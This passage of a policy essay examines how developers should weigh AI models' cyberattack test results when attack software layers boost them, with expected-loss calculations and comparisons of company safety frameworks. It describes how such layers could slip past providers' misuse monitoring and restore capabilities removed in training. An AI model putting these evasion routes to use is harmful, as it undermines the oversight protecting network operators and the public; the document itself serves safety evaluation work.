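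This approach lets a developer add safeguards immediately and investigate later how much the model and the software each contributed. The developer only has to decide whether the model's failures show that attackers would fail too. If a model fails with a shell but succeeds with an abstraction layer, the failure with the shell doesn't show this.

The developer needs to know what evidence would rule the danger out. If the possibility of better software is enough to keep a model in the dangerous category, no model can ever leave it. A more workable rule would clear a model if it failed on realistic networks with the best added software the testers could find or build. A developer could also clear it if a script did just as well with the same software, since the model would then be adding little.

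A precautionary label can also leave it unclear what the developer must do. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August it stopped some work on Astra and continued other work under stricter controls. Whether this kept the promise depends partly on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold. A policy should state what happens when a developer cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold, because the developer may otherwise use that uncertainty to avoid the stricter requirement.

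### The cost of counting every assisted success

A developer that ignores all assisted results may release a model that becomes dangerous as soon as someone finishes a fairly small engineering project. One professional built a prototype attack framework in about two weeks, and attackers in 2026 could download others.

Suppose instead that the developer counts every assisted success. Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model from 2024, achieved every goal in all five trials on the Colonial Pipeline-style network when it used Incalmo. If that were enough to cross a threshold, nearly every capable model released since would cross it too. The developer could no longer use the threshold to identify which models need special treatment, and would have to put expensive safeguards on its cheapest products or stop taking the threshold seriously.

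Harder tests would solve part of this problem. Haiku 3.5 succeeded on a network with known flaws and no defenders, but it might fail with the same software on a network that is patched and monitored. If a stronger model succeeded there, the threshold would again distinguish between the two models. This is a good reason to keep the requirement for hardened targets and to run assisted tests on targets that meet it.

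Harder tests won't help if a very good layer lets weak models succeed even against strong defences. All these models would then be dangerous when combined with the layer, but knowing this wouldn't help anyone decide about the next model. For that, the developer needs to know how much harm the new model would add.

### A worked decision

Suppose a model can attack real networks only with a software layer that attackers don't yet have. In this invented example, there is a 30% chance that attackers will build the layer, their attacks would then cause a loss of 100, and safeguards that prevent the whole loss would cost 10. The expected loss without safeguards is 0.3 × 100 = 30, so the safeguards are worth buying even though attackers probably won't build the layer.

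Now suppose that attackers could use existing models with the same layer to cause 90% of that harm. The new model adds the other 10%, so its expected added loss is 30 × 0.1 = 3, which is less than the cost of the safeguards. This reverses the decision, although the new model's test results haven't changed.

More generally, the safeguards are worth buying if

*p* × *L* × (1 − *e*) > *C*

where *p* is the chance that attackers get the layer, *L* is the loss if they do, *e* is the share of that loss that existing models already make possible, and *C* is the cost of the safeguards. With the numbers above, the decision changes when *e* passes two-thirds. If *e* is 90%, even certainty that attackers will get the layer only raises the added loss to 10, exactly what the safeguards cost.

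The marginal-risk argument is unusually strong for assisted results. A software layer that makes up for one model's weaknesses probably makes up for other models' weaknesses too. Models of very different strength got similar results with Incalmo, which suggests that an attacker who had the layer could often have succeeded without the newest model. One more model is therefore likely to add less to a danger the more that danger depends on the software.

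### Is the harm really already possible?

The argument fails if attackers can't use the existing models. A developer might point to a rival's equally capable model, but that model may refuse malicious requests, and the rival may ban people who make them.

Suppose existing models could enable 90% of the harm, but their safeguards prevent half of that. Attackers can then cause only 45% of the harm without the new model. Releasing the new model without safeguards adds the other 55%, or 16.5 in the example, so its safeguards are again worth buying.

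| Situation | Expected added loss | Safeguards at a cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No comparable model exists | 0.3 × 100 × 1 = 30 | Worth buying |
| Existing models allow 90% of the harm | 0.3 × 100 × 0.1 = 3 | Not worth buying |
| Existing models could allow 90%, but their safeguards prevent half of that | 0.3 × 100 × 0.55 = 16.5 | Worth buying |
| Attackers already have the layer, and existing models allow 90% | 1 × 100 × 0.1 = 10 | Break-even |

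When Google assesses the remaining risk of a release, it considers both what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them.

The comparison also treats other developers' behaviour as fixed. Suppose two companies have equivalent models, and each could add safeguards at a cost of 10. If only one does, attackers use the other's model and the expected loss stays at 30. Each company can therefore correctly calculate that its own safeguards would achieve nothing, so the marginal-risk argument gives it a reason not to add them. But if both added them, they would spend 20 in total and prevent a loss of 30, which would leave both better off than doing nothing.

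Anthropic describes a similar collective action problem in its 2026 policy and concludes that it can't promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations regardless of what competitors do. But if a marginal-risk argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk.

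OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions slow a race to the bottom, but remaining more protective still lets OpenAI's standards fall a long way if the other developer has almost no safeguards.

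Another difficulty is that the baseline changes with each release if each model is compared with its predecessor. If every model adds an expected loss of 3, ten releases add 30, yet no single release seems to justify safeguards that cost 10. This calculation is misleading if one set of safeguards can protect several models, as OpenAI says many of its safeguards can, because spending 10 once might have prevented most of the 30.

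Fixed baselines avoid this drift. Google compares its models with a world without generative AI, and OpenAI decides which dangers to track by asking whether they were already possible with tools from around 2021. By contrast, Anthropic uses a moving baseline in its draft scale for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a famous software flaw. Help with finding the flaw before it became public would have been a major gain for attackers, but the same help now counts as no gain because ordinary scanners can find it.

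A fixed baseline suits a threshold because it shows whether a kind of attack has become easier than it used to be. A moving baseline is more useful for choosing safeguards, since it shows whether restricting one model would help. If a developer also uses a moving baseline for the threshold, a serious danger can disappear from its records because it has become common.

### Hosted models and downloadable ones

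A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct a mistaken verdict. If it would notice and stop the misuse after a tenth of the damage, the expected loss of 30 in the example falls to 3. The company could then reasonably start with light restrictions and tighten them later.

A developer that hosts its model can also restrict some uses and allow others. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. When users ask Fable 5 about cybersecurity, Anthropic's chatbot passes the question to another model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic also released the same underlying model, without some of these safeguards, as a new version of Mythos. A developer can therefore still release a hosted model that crosses a threshold.

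Monitoring may work less well against an attacker who uses an abstraction layer. The exploits run on the attacker's computer, so the AI company sees only the model's orders and short reports of the results. The company might recognise a well-known layer such as Incalmo if the prompt includes the layer's documentation, but a private layer could use harmless-sounding names for its orders. The espionage group that Anthropic detected in 2025 had already made each of its tasks look legitimate. A company shouldn't assume it would notice misuse quickly until it has tested its monitoring against an attack that uses a layer.

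A developer that releases a model's parameters can't correct a mistaken verdict in these ways, so attackers have years to build the layer. If they have a 30% chance of building it each year, the chance that they do so within three years is about 66% (1 − 0.7³), and the expected loss in the example rises from 30 to 66. This is an upper estimate, because better open-weight models will probably appear in that time, and the older model will then add less.

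The marginal-risk argument is also weakest for the first open-weight model that works well with a layer, because attackers can then use the two together without any company being able to monitor them or switch the model off. The developer should base the decision to release that model's parameters on its assisted result, even if the model fails every test with a shell.

Some policies allow developers to treat the two kinds of release differently. OpenAI lists the release of a model's parameters among the changes that can make an earlier assessment inapplicable. Google recommends protecting the parameters of any model that reaches its cyber threshold, unless the benefits of releasing them outweigh the risks. METR's example framework includes a marginal-risk rule, under which a developer need not protect a model from theft if a more capable one is already available to download.

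### Could software restore what training left out?

A developer can try to make an open-weight model worse at hacking instead of withholding it. The Frontier Model Forum lists this as a possible safeguard called "capability limitations", which are changes to training that keep a model from acquiring harmful knowledge or abilities.

Suppose a developer removes cyberattack material from an open-weight model's training, and this reduces the model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%. If the developer's previous model scored 30%, the removal has cancelled only a sixth of the improvement.

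An abstraction layer might restore much of what the developer removed. If the removed material mainly taught the model about particular flaws and how to exploit them, the layer could supply the same knowledge as ready-made code, as Incalmo seems to have done for Sonnet 3.5 on the Equifax-style network.

The layer would help less if the material had also taught the model how attackers make decisions, such as which machine to try next or when to abandon a plan. Incalmo leaves most of those decisions to the model. Attackers might restore this knowledge in other ways, such as giving the model written instructions, training it further on public examples or automatically rewriting its scaffold, as Fan and colleagues did.

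The developer could answer the question with a small experiment if it kept a version of the model from before the removal. It could run both versions on the same networks, first with a shell and then with a layer. If the difference between the versions disappeared with the layer, outside software would have restored the missing ability. If the difference remained, the removal would also protect against attackers with good software. There seems to be no published test of this kind.

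The removal may still be worthwhile, because it slows some attackers and may stop those who only download the model and ask it for help. But the developer shouldn't use the 80% score to estimate what a determined attacker could get from the model. The 90% score shows roughly what the model could do if it had the missing knowledge, and a good layer might raise that score.

### Rules that developers could adopt

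The easiest change would be for developers to report results at each level of help: with a shell, with the best public scaffold, and with a layer built for the test. They should also report how a script does with the same layer, because that would show how much the model contributes. Publishing these results would not by itself settle which one should decide whether a threshold is crossed. For example, OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent at three levels of help but did not say which level its verdict relied on.

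Developers could therefore decide in advance what each result will trigger. One possible model is Google's 2026 framework, which introduced "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant risks that appear below its main thresholds, with proportionate safeguards at each level. Google has set these levels for biological, chemical and similar weapons and for misaligned AI, but not for cyber attacks. Success with an abstraction layer would be a sensible trigger for a cyber level.

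The following table shows one version of such a scheme. It assumes tests on realistic, defended networks and accounts for what other models already make possible.

| Test result | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Fails even with the best layer available | Ordinary monitoring | Release, if it also fails after further training |
| Succeeds only with a layer | Monitoring tested against layers, limits on suspicious accounts | Withhold, unless equally useful open models are already available |
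| Succeeds with a shell | Strong safeguards before release | Withhold, unless equally useful open models are already available |

For an open-weight model, success with a layer has the same consequence as success with a shell, because anyone can add the layer after release. For a hosted model the difference still matters, because the company can respond if attackers start using a layer. The scheme's middle row is weak because the line between a layer and a generous set of tools isn't sharp, and because a developer could avoid that row by testing with a poor layer. Independent testers would need to choose, or at least approve, the layer.

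A safety margin would give developers more time. Google sets "alert thresholds" meant to warn it before a model reaches the main threshold, and it may adjust them if progress speeds up. METR's example cyber threshold includes a number, so it would be easy to set an alert below it. A model crosses METR's threshold if, after good elicitation, it succeeds half the time at hacking tasks that take a typical expert eight hours. A developer could set the alert at four hours.

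AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of task models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, that alert would give slightly under five months' notice. But a new software layer might take a model past both numbers in a day. An assisted test is a better guide to that danger than a fixed margin, because it measures how much the software adds to that model.

Even then, somebody may build a better scaffold after the test. Developers should retest a hosted model when that happens, but their rules mostly tie new assessments to changes in the model or in how they deploy it. Under Google's rules, for example, a later version of a model needs a new assessment if its abilities have increased materially. New attack software from an outside developer changes neither the model nor its deployment. METR's example framework comes closer to covering this case because it includes a full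 assessment of a developer's most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Developers could add a simpler rule to retest within a few weeks whenever a public scaffold clearly outperforms the one they used.

The developer of an open-weight model should pay for the most thorough assisted test before it publishes the parameters, because that is when it can do most to prevent harm. A retest after release comes too late to change the decision to release the model, but it could still help defenders decide which flaws to fix first and help the developer judge whether its next model needs different treatment.
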